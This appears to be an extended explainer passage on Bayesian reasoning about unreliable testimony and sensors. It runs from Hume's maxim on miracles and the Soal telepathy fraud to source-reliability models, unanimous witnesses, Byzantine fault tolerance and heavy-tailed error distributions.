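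One way to raise the ceiling is to make deception less probable in advance. In Mrs Stewart's case, the experimenters would have needed precautions strict enough to push the combined prior of every trick and mistake below that of telepathy. Another way is to obtain evidence that a deceiver would find hard to produce. To bring the two explanations to even odds in the example above, the new evidence would have to be a thousand times more probable if the content were true than under deception. Witnesses can provide such evidence if they really are independent.

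Jaynes ran into the ceiling himself. He and his student G. L. Bretthorst developed a method for measuring frequencies in signals, and reported that its resolution was orders of magnitude better than the usual method's. He thought people would have believed a 50% improvement at once, but the true figure made them look like charlatans. They won acceptance by giving away their programs so that doubters could try the method on data they chose themselves, a test that a fraudulent method would probably have failed.

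A report can be below the ceiling and still be true. Jaynes notes that when Laplace was young, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky. In 1803 a fall at L'Aigle in France left fragments that the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot and others could study, and scientists, including Laplace, changed their minds. Disbelief may have been reasonable before then, given what people knew about mechanics and about storytellers.

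### How one report can drive two people apart

Jaynes shows that two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and end up further apart. Suppose a believer gives telepathy a prior of 1%, a doubter gives it one in a million, and both give deception one in a thousand. After reading about Mrs Stewart, the believer's probability of telepathy is about 91% and the doubter's is 0.1%. The gap between them has grown from about one percentage point to about 91.

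Jaynes goes further and claims that if people consider deception more probable than a claim, hearing the claim has the opposite of its intended effect. A commenter on the blog post *converging and diverging views* (2009) objected that a liar's claim shouldn't make anyone believe it less, unless the liar is more likely to make the claim when it is false. The commenter is right about the arithmetic. The doubter's probability of telepathy rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, while the doubter's trust in the experimenters fell.

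Hearing a claim can make it less believable when the source is more likely to make it if it is false than if it is true. Suppose two customers each think there is a 5% chance that their bank is in trouble, and the bank then announces that all deposits are safe. One customer assumes that sound banks publish such notices 90% of the time and troubled ones 30% of the time, and lowers the probability of trouble to about 2%. The other agrees about troubled banks but thinks that sound ones publish such notices only 1% of the time, and raises the probability to about 61%. Their conclusions differ because they disagree about the protocol banks follow in deciding whether to publish a notice.

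Jaynes uses differences in trust to explain why scientists often settle a question quickly while political arguments polarise. Scientists mostly believe their colleagues' reports, while people who follow politics expect everyone to mislead them. He estimates that only about one published experiment in a decade turns out to be wrong, which is surely far too low, but his explanation depends only on a difference in trust between the two fields.

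### Hume's maxim on miracles

In "Of Miracles", a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the philosopher David Hume proposed that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact" it reports. He added that even then, the evidence against the miracle offsets some of the testimony's force, leaving less confidence than the testimony would give alone.

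Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, turns this maxim into a formula. Suppose that testimony of a certain kind is false with probability *f*, whatever it reports, and that the event has a prior probability *m*. A witness can say only that the event happened or that it didn't. The probability that the event happens and the witness correctly reports it is *m*(1 − *f*). The probability that it doesn't happen and the witness wrongly reports it is (1 − *m*)*f*. The event is then more probable than not when:

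(1 − m)f < m(1 − f)

The *mf* terms cancel, leaving *f* < *m*. The event is credible only if false testimony of that kind is rarer than the event, which closely matches Hume's wording. *A Bayesian proof of a humean principle* (Gillies, 1991) also formalizes Hume's principle and proves it from Bayesian assumptions.

Millican illustrates the rule with a medical test. A genetic condition affects one person in a million, and the test for it is wrong one time in a thousand, whether or not the person has the condition. Someone who tests positive has only a 1 in 1,002 chance of having it. This is the base-rate problem from the first section, and it has the same ceiling of about 0.1%, with a mistaken test in place of a deceiver.

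### Price's reply from the lottery

Richard Price, the minister who had published Thomas Bayes's theorem, answered Hume in 1767. According to *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013), Price's main point about probability was that Hume had underestimated what several independent witnesses could establish. He also gave a counterexample that needs only one source.

A newspaper reports that ticket 482,913 has won a lottery with a million tickets. The prior probability of that result was one in a million. Suppose the newspaper prints the wrong number once in a hundred draws. Under the rule *f* < *m*, readers should reject the report, because an error is 10,000 times more probable than a win for that ticket. They would have to reject every lottery result the newspaper printed, though 99% of the results are correct.

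The mistake is to compare the win with the probability of *any* error. If the newspaper errs, it could print any of 999,999 wrong numbers, and nothing makes 482,913 a likelier misprint than the rest. The relevant weights are:

| | Prior | Probability of this report | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 482,913 won | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.00000099 |
| Another ticket won | 0.999999 | 0.01 / 999,999 | 0.00000001 |

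The report is 99% likely to be true, the same as the newspaper's general reliability. The low prior cancels out because the chance of an error is spread over as many possible results as the chance of a win.

Now suppose a man says that he has won the lottery. His chance of winning was also one in a million. If only one ticket holder in 10,000 would falsely claim to have won, the probability that he is telling the truth is 0.000001/(0.000001 + 0.0001), or about 1%. Someone who lies about winning names himself, so the error isn't spread over a million other people. Defining *f* as the probability of this particular false report repairs Hume's rule. That probability is one in 100 million for the newspaper, well below the prior of one in a million, but one in 10,000 for the man, well above the prior.

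Most everyday news is like the newspaper's lottery report. Millican's example is a BBC announcement that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the 1967 Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence. Even if one in 20 such announcements contained a mistake, listeners would be right to believe this one, because a mistake would hardly ever produce that particular horse and pile-up.

Price drew too general a conclusion from such cases. He claimed that where nobody intends to deceive, an event is as probable as the testimony for it is reliable. That holds for the newspaper but not for the medical test, which is right 99.9% of the time, yet a positive result still leaves the condition very improbable. When the test is wrong about a healthy person, it can only report the disease.

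### Earman's attack on Hume, and a defence

The philosopher of science John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), sides with Price and calls most of Hume's argument unoriginal and the rest almost worthless. He mainly objects that Hume wanted a single argument to dispose of all miracle stories. Earman thinks evidence must be able, in principle, to establish even a resurrection or a UFO landing. He expects the evidence to fall short in most actual cases, perhaps all, but says people can find that out only by examining each one.

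Earman also argues that Hume's maxim is trivial. He reads it as comparing the probability of the miracle with the probability of no miracle *after* the testimony has arrived. On that reading, people should believe a miracle only when the testimony has made it more probable than not, which is true but doesn't help anyone decide when that is. In Earman's view, Hume's account of induction also gives a well-confirmed law of nature a probability of 1, so no testimony could ever count against it. If so, Hume was dogmatic in the sense of the first section.

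Millican rejects both readings. He quotes a 1761 letter in which Hume said that proofs come in degrees and that a stronger proof overcomes a weaker one, which would make no sense if the law already had a probability of 1. He also argues that Hume weighs the reliability of a kind of testimony "considered apart and in itself" against the improbability of the event. A person can estimate those two quantities separately, so the maxim gives real guidance. The medical test shows this, because most people who got a positive result would worry far too much.

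Millican agrees that the maxim has a serious weakness, because it assumes that a kind of testimony is equally reliable whatever it reports. Someone looking across a misty Scottish loch at dusk is much more likely to mistake a log for a monster than a monster for a log. Hume knew of such biases and wrote about people's love of the marvellous, but his maxim doesn't account for them.

Millican shows that Hume's maxim is neither empty nor dogmatic, but Earman and Price are right that it fails as a general rule. It works for yes-or-no reports with equal error rates, and needs the lottery correction elsewhere. Neither side can supply the prior for a miracle, because it depends on a person's other beliefs. *Weighing Up Hume on Miracles* (Millican, 2025) quotes John Locke's view that strangeness needn't weaken good testimony to a miracle that suits God's purposes. A reader who shares Locke's beliefs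 about God will start with a much higher prior than Hume did, and may believe testimony that Hume would reasonably have dismissed.

### When "deception" seems to explain everything

A suspicious manager could have blamed a thief if the clinic's thermometer had shown 30 °C or −10 °C, too. It may seem unfair that an explanation that fits every possible reading can compete with one that predicts a particular reading.

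Such an explanation spreads its probability over many possible observations, so Bayes' rule already penalises it. In the first table, the probability of a 25 °C reading given tampering was 0.5, because a particular thief with a particular plan would probably choose that value. If the manager can say only that someone might have set the display to any of 100 values for some unknown reason, that probability drops to 0.01, and the final probability of tampering falls from 14% to about 0.3%.

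The manager can't give tampering more weight by inventing the details afterwards. A prankster whose favourite number is 25 would explain the reading perfectly, but he is only one of a hundred equally plausible pranksters, each with a different favourite number, so his prior is a hundredth of the prior for tampering. The weight is the same either way, because a prior of 0.000001 times a likelihood of 1 equals a prior of 0.0001 times a likelihood of 0.01. Statisticians call this kind of penalty an Occam factor.

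Telepathy is also penalised for not predicting the score in advance. Jaynes gave Mrs Stewart a success rate of 25.36% because that was the rate in the data, but no theory of telepathy had predicted that figure. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, each possible score from 0 to 37,100 has a probability of 1 in 37,101, which is about 180 times lower than the observed score's probability under the best-fitting rate. A factor of 180 is far too small to rescue chance, which is behind by a factor of 10^136. The penalty doesn't help telepathy against deception either, because neither explanation predicts the score more precisely than the other.

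A vague suspicion of cheating therefore justifies doubt, but investigators need a specific accusation to confirm it. Soal had earlier reported similar success with Basil Shackleton. Gretl Albert, who took part in one of those sittings, said she had seen Soal changing ones into fours and fives on the score sheets. If she was right, that sitting should have too many hits on fours and fives, and ones should be missing. According to The Skeptic's *S.G. Soal*, investigators found this pattern in three of the 40 sittings, most clearly in Albert's, and it could account for all the apparent telepathy in those three. Telepathy gives no reason to expect such a pattern, so the pattern could help distinguish fraud from telepathy, while the scores alone could not.

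In 1978 Betty Markwick found that Soal had reused long sequences of supposedly random target numbers, sometimes with extra digits inserted. *The ESP Experiments of Soal* explains that the extra digits nearly always coincided with correct guesses, and that the scores fell to chance without them. Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal* describes a later study of Mrs Stewart's records by Markwick and Donald West. The study found that most of the score sheets were rewritten copies, some with crudely forged signatures. On the surviving originals, some of the digits that produced hits differed in ink or alignment.

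Four sessions are less clear. In these, Mrs Stewart guessed in Antwerp while the cards were in London. The sheets look genuine and the scores were high, but she posted her guesses to Soal, who could have steamed the envelopes open and altered his own records to match. Nobody has found traces of this. The case for deception in these sessions rests on its prior probability, which is now very high because of what Soal did elsewhere.

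### When nothing on the list fits

The new probabilities in the clinic's table add up to 100% (apart from rounding) because the clinic divided by the total, and they would do so even if all four explanations were wrong. An agent that considers only the explanations on its list can therefore become confident in the least bad of several wrong answers. The person who considers only chance and telepathy makes this mistake with Mrs Stewart's score.

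The usual remedy is to add a row for "something else", which philosophers call the *catch-all hypothesis*. Its prior can come from experience, such as how often past alarms turned out to have a cause that nobody had listed. Its likelihood, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, is harder to choose because "something else" doesn't predict anything in particular. The agent can set this probability low for any one report, as with the vague thief.

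The catch-all row makes little difference for an ordinary reading of 25 °C. With a prior of 0.001 and a probability of 0.01 for the reading, its posterior probability is under 3%. But suppose the display alternates between exactly 5.0 and 25.0 °C every ten minutes for a whole day. A refrigerator can't warm and cool that fast, a jammed probe stays at one value, and neither a thief nor a tired nurse has much reason to produce such a pattern.

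| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the pattern | Share without the catch-all | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real warming | 0.001 | 10^−8 | 14% | 0.9% |
| Fault | 0.005 | 10^−8 | 69% | 4.7% |
| Tampering | 0.0001 | 10^−7 | 14% | 0.9% |
| Internal error | 0.0002 | 10^−8 | 3% | 0.2% |
| Something else | 0.001 | 10^−6 | – | 93% |

Without the catch-all in the last row, the clinic would conclude that the probe had probably jammed and would replace it, even though a jammed probe would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. The exact figures for the catch-all are guesses, but it would still be the most probable row if its weight were a tenth as large.

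A low probability under every listed explanation doesn't by itself show that the list is missing one. Any sufficiently detailed report is improbable, including a report of the winning number in a lottery. The clinic should suspect a gap in its list when it can imagine an ordinary kind of cause that would make the pattern much less surprising. Jaynes makes a similar point about Mrs Stewart. After a few hundred guesses with the same steady excess, common sense would lead us to suspect some unknown systematic cause, even before anyone could say what it was.

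The catch-all gives the clinic a reason to look further but no indication of where to look. A technician might suggest that the software has given the same name to the refrigerator probe and a probe on the office wall. If that happens on 1 day in 10,000 and would produce this pattern one time in ten, its weight is 0.00001, which is 10,000 times that of the catch-all. Since the technician devised this explanation to fit the pattern, it is safer to test it on a new observation. Unplugging the wall probe should make the readings of 25 °C stop. If they continue, the clinic should return most of the probability to "something else" and keep looking.

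## Judging sources by their record and by their agreement

The clinic's estimate that its refrigerator probe is faulty on 1 day in 200 was a guess. The clinic can replace such guesses with evidence about the source. If somebody can check the probe's readings afterwards, its record shows how often it is right. Otherwise, the clinic has to judge the probe by how plausible its readings are and whether other sources agree with it, and both methods can go badly wrong.

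### Learning from a checked record

*Source reliability* is the probability that a source's reports are true. Suppose a nurse compares the probe with a calibrated thermometer once a week, and counts a hit if they agree and a miss if they don't. The clinic can express its opinion of the probe as a *Beta distribution*, a curve over all the possible reliabilities from 0 to 1. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape, and they work like hits and misses that the clinic has already seen. After some real checks:

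expected reliability = (a + hits) / (a + b + hits + misses)

A clinic that starts with a = 2 and b = 1 expects the probe to be right 67% of the time. Nine hits and one miss raise this to 11/13, or 85%, while 90 hits and 10 misses would instead raise it to 89%. The standard deviation falls from about 10 percentage points after ten checks to 3 after a hundred. Another clinic, which trusts the manufacturer and starts with a = 20 and b = 1, begins about 29 points higher. After the same hundred checks, the two clinics are less than 2 points apart.

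Very high reliability takes a long time to establish this way. Starting from a = b = 1, a probe needs 998 hits in a row before its expected reliability reaches 99.9%, which takes 19 years of weekly checks. A report of a very rare event needs a source at least that reliable, so a short record without mistakes isn't enough.

A single figure for reliability can also mislead. If the store warms on one day in 1,000, a probe jammed at 5 °C is right on the other 999 but can never detect warming. The clinic should therefore keep separate records for warm and cold conditions. Suppose another probe reads high in 19 of 20 deliberate warming tests and on 2 of 1,000 cold days. If each record starts from a = b = 1, the chance of a high reading is about 0.91 in a warm store and 0.003 in a cold one, so a high reading has a likelihood ratio of about 300.

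Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) point out in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* that this method treats the outcome of each check as certain. The calibrated thermometer could be wrong too, and so could whatever the clinic used to calibrate it. They accept that the method still makes practical sense, because some outcomes are far more certain than the reports they test. For example, the result of a pregnancy test may be doubtful when the test is taken, but nine months later it is clear whether the result was right. The method also assumes that the source's reliability stays the same. This assumption fails for a probe that is wearing out, and for a deceiver who builds up a good record before telling the lie that matters.

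### Updating on content and reliability together

Often an agent has no record of a source's past reports, as when a stranger phones the clinic to say that its power failed overnight. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann developed a model for this situation. They apply it to scientific instruments in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* and to witnesses in *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of their book *Bayesian Epistemology*. In the model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose reports have nothing to do with the truth. The agent doesn't know which, so it updates its opinion of the source and of what the source reported at the same time.

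Let h be the prior probability of the content, r the prior probability that the source is reliable, and a the chance that a randomiser would make this report. Then:

P(content given report) = h × [r + a(1 − r)] / [h × r + a(1 − r)]

P(reliable given report) = h × r / [h × r + a(1 − r)]

Suppose the clinic gives a power failure a 10% chance, thinks the caller is 60% likely to be reliable, and assumes a randomiser would report a failure half the time. After the call, the probability of a power failure rises to 31%, while the probability that the caller is reliable drops to 23%. In this model, trust in the caller falls whenever the prior probability of the reported event (h) is lower than the chance that a randomiser would report it (a).

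More callers can restore the lost trust if they are independent of each other:

| Callers reporting a failure | Power failed | First caller is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60% |
| 1 | 31% | 23% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 88% | 66% |

When three callers agree, the clinic trusts the first one more than it did before any of them called. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, describes this effect as agreement restoring the credibility that a witness lost. She adds that a witness needn't lose any credibility if the report is improbable only because it is specific, as with a winning lottery number. In Bovens and Hartmann's formula, h and a are then equally small, so trust doesn't change.

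Agreement is also stronger evidence when the reports are specific. Suppose someone left one of the clinic's vaccine boxes on a counter, and each witness has a 60% chance of being reliable and otherwise names a box at random.

| Number of boxes | Probability after one witness | After two who name the same box |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 64% | 96.6% |
| 100 | 60.4% | 99.6% |

As the number of boxes grows, the clinic should become less confident in a single witness's report but more confident in a report from two witnesses who name the same box, because two people guessing at random would hardly ever pick the same box out of 100. Bovens and Hartmann call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

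The weak point of Bovens and Hartmann's model is its assumption that unreliable sources report at random, which Claveau criticises in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. Suppose a temperature probe, with the same numbers as the first caller, reports warming ten times in a row. A probe reporting at random would do that less than once in a thousand tries, so the model raises the probability of warming from 10% to over 99%. But if this probe fails by jamming, it gives the same reading every time, so the nine repeats add nothing and the probability should stay at 31%, its value after the first reading.

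### Judging a source by what it says

If a caller told the clinic that the Earth is flat, the staff would trust the caller less about the power supply too. Most people judge sources this way, and it seems reasonable. The philosopher Erik Olsson turned the practice into a rule that also allows for sources that are wrong more often than right. The agent has a probability P for a claim, and a Beta distribution for the source's reliability with an average of t. When the source supports the claim:

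new P = t × P / [t × P + (1 − t) × (1 − P)]

The agent then adjusts its trust by multiplying the weight of each possible reliability x by xP + (1 − x)(1 − P) and rescaling the weights to total 1. A source therefore gains trust when it agrees with the agent and loses it when it doesn't.

An agent with a wrong belief can come to distrust an accurate source. Suppose the store is warm, but a nurse is 90% sure it is cold. A new probe, which she expects to be right 67% of the time (a = 2, b = 1), keeps reporting that the store is warm.

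| Reports of warmth | Olsson's rule: store is cold | Olsson's rule: trust in the probe | Exact calculation: store is cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 67% | 90% |
| 1 | 82% | 55% | 82% |
| 2 | 79% | 47% | 75% |
| 3 | 81% | 41% | 69% |
| 4 | 86% | 36% | 64% |

The nurse wavers at first. After two reports, her trust in the probe falls below 50%, so she expects it to be wrong more often than right. From then on, each report of warmth makes her *more* confident that the store is cold. She has no motive for this and applies the rule correctly.

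The last column comes from an agent that tracks temperature and reliability together, so it remembers that if the store is warm, the probe has been right every time. Its odds that the store is cold are 9 to n + 1 after n reports, so they keep falling. Olsson's rule stores the opinions about temperature and reliability separately and loses the connection between them. For reasons like this, von Sydow and colleagues call agents that use the rule "naive" Bayesians, and treat it as a rule of thumb to test by experiment.

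Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, ran such a test. Their simulated agents received ten reports about a yes-or-no claim from a source whose true reliability could be anything from 0 to 1. Some agents adjusted their trust using Olsson's rule, while others kept it fixed at about two-thirds. Over a thousand runs at each setting, the two groups had very similar average errors. When the source was right more often than wrong, the agents that adjusted their trust did slightly worse.

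Neither group coped with sources that were mostly wrong. Olsson's rule can represent a consistent liar, but an agent that starts with some trust and no other information can't recognise one, because a long run of consistent lies looks the same as a long run of truths. Even with the exact calculation, if the store were really cold and the probe always wrong, that agent would move steadily towards believing the store was warm.

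Agents that already knew how often claims of this kind are true benefited more from adjusting their trust, though their errors remained large over much of the range. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, Merdes's summary of a related simulation in the Computational Model Library, similarly reports that the strategy fails under unfavourable conditions but beats a fixed guess if the agent's background knowledge is accurate enough.

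In 2019 the same three researchers, von Sydow and colleagues, got a somewhat more hopeful result with a network of 50 agents. Each agent could receive evidence from the world about a claim, which was always true, and tell its neighbours once it was confident. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, agents that talked and adjusted their trust were ahead at first, but agents that talked and kept their trust fixed later overtook them. Some of the networks whose agents adjusted their trust split into two camps with opposite beliefs, each treating the other's reports as evidence for its own view. Isolated agents with fixed trust were the slowest, but the researchers expect them to do best in the very long run because they have no feedback loop to trap them.

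An agent can reasonably trust a source less after an implausible report if it has good evidence from elsewhere against what the report claims. But it should not treat the source's reports as evidence that the opposite is true unless it has a checked record in which the source was wrong more often than right.

### A second thermometer

The clinic can use a second source to test the first without knowing the true temperature. After the first thermometer read 25 °C, the clinic put real warming at 56%, a fault at 28%, tampering at 14% and internal error at 1%. Suppose a second thermometer in the same store also reads 25 °C.

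| Explanation | Weight after the first reading | Probability that the second also reads 25 °C | New weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real warming | 0.0002 | 0.9 | 0.00018 | 91% |
| Independent fault | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | under 0.01% |
| Tampering | 0.00005 | 0.3 | 0.000015 | 8% |
| Internal error | 0.000004 | 0.5 | 0.000002 | 1% |

If the first probe broke, the second would have to break on the same day (0.005) and also show 25 °C (0.02), a combined probability of 0.0001. A thief who has altered one display may well have altered the other, and a nurse or a program that misplaces a decimal point once will often do it again. The second reading therefore almost rules out separate faults, but tampering remains more than half as probable as before, and the probability of internal error stays about the same.

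A *common cause* is a single fault, deceiver or internal error that makes several reports wrong together. The table assumes that the thermometers develop faults independently. If instead a tenth of the faults occur in a hub that both thermometers use, and a hub fault gives both the same reading, the probability of a fault rises from under 0.01% to about 5%, and the probability of real warming drops to 87%.

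If more thermometers on that hub all read 25 °C, their agreement would eventually count against real warming, because each one gives that reading with a probability of 0.9 in a warm store but every time under a hub fault. Once 30 thermometers agree, a hub fault is more probable than real warming. The clinic would learn much more from one thermometer that a nurse brings from home. If a thief had only a 1% chance of having tampered with it, its agreement with the first probe would raise the probability of real warming to nearly 99% and cut the probability of tampering to about 0.3%.

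### Babbage's independent witnesses

Hume claimed that no number of witnesses could establish a miracle. Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, argued against him using the power of agreement among independent witnesses. In *Chapter X. On Hume's Argument against Miracles*, from an 1838 book, Babbage accepted Hume's test but said that only putting numbers on both sides could settle the claim.

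Babbage imagined witnesses who are right 99 times in 100 and have no connection with each other. If two such witnesses make 10,000 statements, both are right 9,801 times, one is wrong 198 times, and both are wrong once. The odds against six witnesses all being wrong are a trillion to one. Babbage estimated the odds against a dead man's return to life, on Hume's principles, at 200 billion to one, so six witnesses were enough to make it less likely that they were all wrong than that the man had returned to life.

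In *Appendix Note E, On Hume's Argument against Miracles*, Babbage refined the calculation. If m people have died and none has come back, he put the probability that the next one will at 1/(m + 2), which is the expected reliability formula above with a = b = 1 and no hits. He took m to be a trillion. A witness who tells ten truths for every falsehood multiplies the odds of the event by 10. Babbage wanted the probability that the witnesses were wrong to be smaller than the original probability of the miracle, and found that this takes 25 such witnesses, or 13 who tell a hundred truths for every falsehood. If the miracle only has to be more probable than not, the same arithmetic gives 13 witnesses of the first kind or 7 of the second.

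The calculation counters Hume's claim that no number of witnesses could be enough. If each witness is right more often than wrong, some finite number of them will overcome any prior above zero. This holds only if the witnesses are independent. Babbage excluded collusion from the argument because he thought nobody had yet collected the facts needed to treat it mathematically.

Even a small chance of collusion limits how much agreement among witnesses can support a claim, as with Mrs Stewart's card guesses. If there is a one in a million chance that all the witnesses are repeating the same invented story, a miracle with a prior of one in a trillion is still about a million times less probable than the invention, whether there are 25 witnesses or 25,000.

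### When unanimous agreement lowers confidence

If witnesses often make mistakes, complete agreement between them is surprising. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out what this means for identity parades, in which a witness tries to pick a criminal out of a line of people.

Gunn and colleagues took their error rates from an experiment in which people watched a simulated crime. When the culprit was in the identity parade, 48% of the witnesses failed to pick him, so a guilty suspect has a 52% chance of being identified. When he was absent, 80% picked someone anyway. Gunn and colleagues assume that these witnesses choose at random among six people, which gives an innocent suspect a 13% chance of being identified.

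Next they add a hidden failure. In a small share of parades something is wrong for every witness, perhaps because the suspect is the only one who fits the description. Each witness then picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether he is guilty or not. The suspect is 50% likely to be guilty to begin with. These inputs give the following probabilities of guilt when every witness picks the suspect:

| Unanimous witnesses | No biased parades | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
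|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 97.7% | 58.5% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 54.0% | 50.0% |

With a bias rate of 1%, confidence falls after the third witness and never reaches 95%. With a rate of 1 in 10,000, confidence falls after the fifth, and ten witnesses are less convincing than three.

In a fair identity parade, each witness has a 48% chance of missing a guilty man, so ten witnesses would all pick him only 0.14% of the time. In a biased parade, all ten would pick the suspect 35% of the time. Unanimity is about 240 times more probable when the parade is biased, which easily outweighs the rarity of bias. Because a biased parade gives no information about guilt, the probability of guilt falls back toward the original 50%.

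The case against the suspect is stronger if a few witnesses do not pick him. With the 1% bias rate, the probability of guilt is 58.5% if all ten witnesses pick the suspect, about 82% if nine do, and over 99% if seven do. Seven is close to the number expected from a fair parade with a guilty suspect. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a Talmudic rule that required a court of 23 judges to acquit a defendant they unanimously found guilty.

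The exact turning points depend on assumptions that real parades won't meet. Gunn and colleagues treat bias as all or nothing and apply it to every witness. They chose the 1% rate for illustration, though they suspect that lower rates are too optimistic. If witnesses to a biased parade were still slightly more likely to pick a guilty man, confidence would fall at first and then slowly climb back towards certainty. An investigator who gets more agreement than the sources' known error rates would produce should look for a common cause, rather than treat three witnesses as the ideal number.

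A computer that repeats its own checks has the same problem. The Rabin-Miller test, which cryptographic programs use to check whether a number is prime, wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time. After 64 independent runs, the chance of a mistake should be at most 2^−128. Gunn and colleagues estimate a 2.6 × 10^−13 chance that, over a month, a stray memory error flips a particular bit of the program and makes it accept non-primes every time. That chance is more than 2^80 times the intended risk, and error-correcting memory can reduce it, but further runs on the same machine can't.

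### How many sources must be honest

The calculations so far need a probability for each kind of failure. Engineers often prefer a guarantee that holds whatever the bad sensors report, as long as at most f sensors are bad.

For a single quantity such as the store's temperature, 2f + 1 sensors are enough to tolerate f bad ones if the agent takes the median, the middle reading in sorted order. Suppose five thermometers show 4.8, 5.0, 5.3, 25 and 25 °C, and at most two are bad. The median is 5.3 °C, while the average is 13 °C. At least three of the thermometers are good, so the bad ones can't fill the middle place and both places on one side of it. The median therefore lies between the lowest and highest good readings. With only 2f sensors, the agent has no such guarantee. If two thermometers show 5 °C and two show 25 °C, either pair could be the bad one.

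*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, showed that the requirement rises to 3f + 1 when several computers have to agree on an action by exchanging messages. Suppose computer A sends an order to B and C, which each control one of two locks on the vaccine store, and one of the three computers may be lying. B receives "open" from A, but C tells B that A's order was "lock". B can't tell whether A sent different orders or C is lying about the order it received. If C is the liar, B ought to obey A, so B has to obey A whenever it sees these messages. But if A is the liar and sent "lock" to C, then C is in the same position and obeys A too, so one lock opens while the other stays shut.

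A fourth computer, D, solves this. B, C and D tell each other what A sent them, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If A is honest and one of the others lies, each honest receiver has two true versions and one false one, so it follows the true one. If A is the liar, B, C and D are all honest, so they see the same three versions and reach the same decision.

The extra computers are necessary because a liar can tell different computers different things and nobody can prove what it said. If A had to put a digital signature on its orders that the others couldn't forge, C could show B the signed order to lock, which would expose A. Three computers would then be enough. The clinic doesn't need the larger number either, because one agent reads all five thermometers.

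Keith Marzullo's method, from the 1980s, suits sensors that report a range rather than a single value. A working sensor's range always includes the true value. With n sensors of which at most f are bad, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the ranges, so the agent reports the smallest interval that covers every value lying in that many ranges. Suppose four thermometers give 4 to 6, 4.5 to 6.5, 5 to 7 and 24 to 26 °C, and at most one is bad. Only values from 5 to 6 °C lie in at least three of the ranges, so the agent reports 5 to 6 °C. If the bad thermometer gives 5.8 to 7.8 °C instead, this subtler error widens the reported interval to 5 to 6.5 °C, which still includes the true temperature.

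The maximum width of Marzullo's interval depends on f, the number of sensors that may be bad. If f is less than half the total, at least one sensor's range covers the whole interval, so the interval can't be wider than that range, but that sensor may be a bad one with a uselessly wide range. If f is less than a third of the total, more than f ranges cover the whole interval. At least one of them must belong to a working sensor, so the interval can't be wider than that sensor's range.

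Sensors in a larger system often measure different things. One might record a refrigerator's temperature and another its compressor's power use, and a model of the refrigerator connects the two over time. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) study systems in which each state determines the next by a known linear rule. They examine when an agent can work out the true state even though an attacker controls some of the sensors. The attacker can make those sensors report anything but can't switch to different ones over time. The agent can recover the true state only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors.

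An honest majority isn't always enough, though. Suppose two states of the refrigerator would produce different readings on only two of its five sensors. An attacker who controls one of those two can make it give the reading expected in the wrong state. Those two sensors then support different states and the other three fit both, so the agent can't tell which state is real, even though four of the five sensors are honest. The agent can withstand q bad sensors only if every pair of possible states would produce different readings on at least 2q + 1 sensors.

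All of these limits depend only on how many sensors are bad, not on why, so a single shared cause can exceed them. Nine thermometers that share one hub can all fail together, which makes their median worthless. If the clinic splits them evenly among three separate hubs, a fault in one hub corrupts only three readings, and the median of nine can withstand four.

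## Telling bad readings from real changes in numerical data

A clinic with only one refrigerator thermometer can't take the median of several, so it has to compare each reading with the temperature it expected. Its conclusion depends on the shape of the probability distributions it uses. The normal distribution, the most common choice, works badly when the reading is far from the expected temperature.

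### Why normal distributions produce a false compromise

Suppose the clinic's existing knowledge of the store's temperature is a normal distribution centred on 5 °C with a standard deviation of 1. The thermometer's errors are also normal with a standard deviation of 1, and it shows 25 °C. Bayes' rule then weights each source by one over its variance:

posterior mean = (5/1² + 25/1²) / (1/1² + 1/1²) = 15 °C

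The posterior standard deviation is about 0.7, so the clinic is now 95% sure that the store is between 13.6 and 16.4 °C. Yet 15 °C is ten standard deviations from both the prior and the reading. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (2020) notes that the normal model's posterior ends up far from both sources of information when they conflict. The posterior would have been just as narrow if the thermometer had shown 5 °C, so the clinic cannot tell from its width that the sources disagreed.

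The compromise occurs because the density of the normal distribution falls so quickly away from its centre. An error of z standard deviations has exp(−z²/2) times the density of no error. One error of 20 standard deviations is therefore about 10^43 times less probable than two separate errors of 10, so the estimate falls midway between the conflicting values.

A *heavy-tailed* distribution falls more slowly, so it allows for occasional huge errors. In the Cauchy distribution, for example, the density at a distance z from the centre is proportional to 1/(1 + z²). An error of 20 then has 1/401 of the density of an error of zero, compared with about 10^−87 under the normal distribution. The table shows the clinic's average estimate of the temperature when it uses a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1 for the reading, and when it uses one for the prior instead.

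| Reading | Both normal | Heavy-tailed reading | Heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| 8 °C | 6.5 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| 10 °C | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| 15 °C | 10.0 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| 25 °C | 15.0 | 5.1 | 24.9 |

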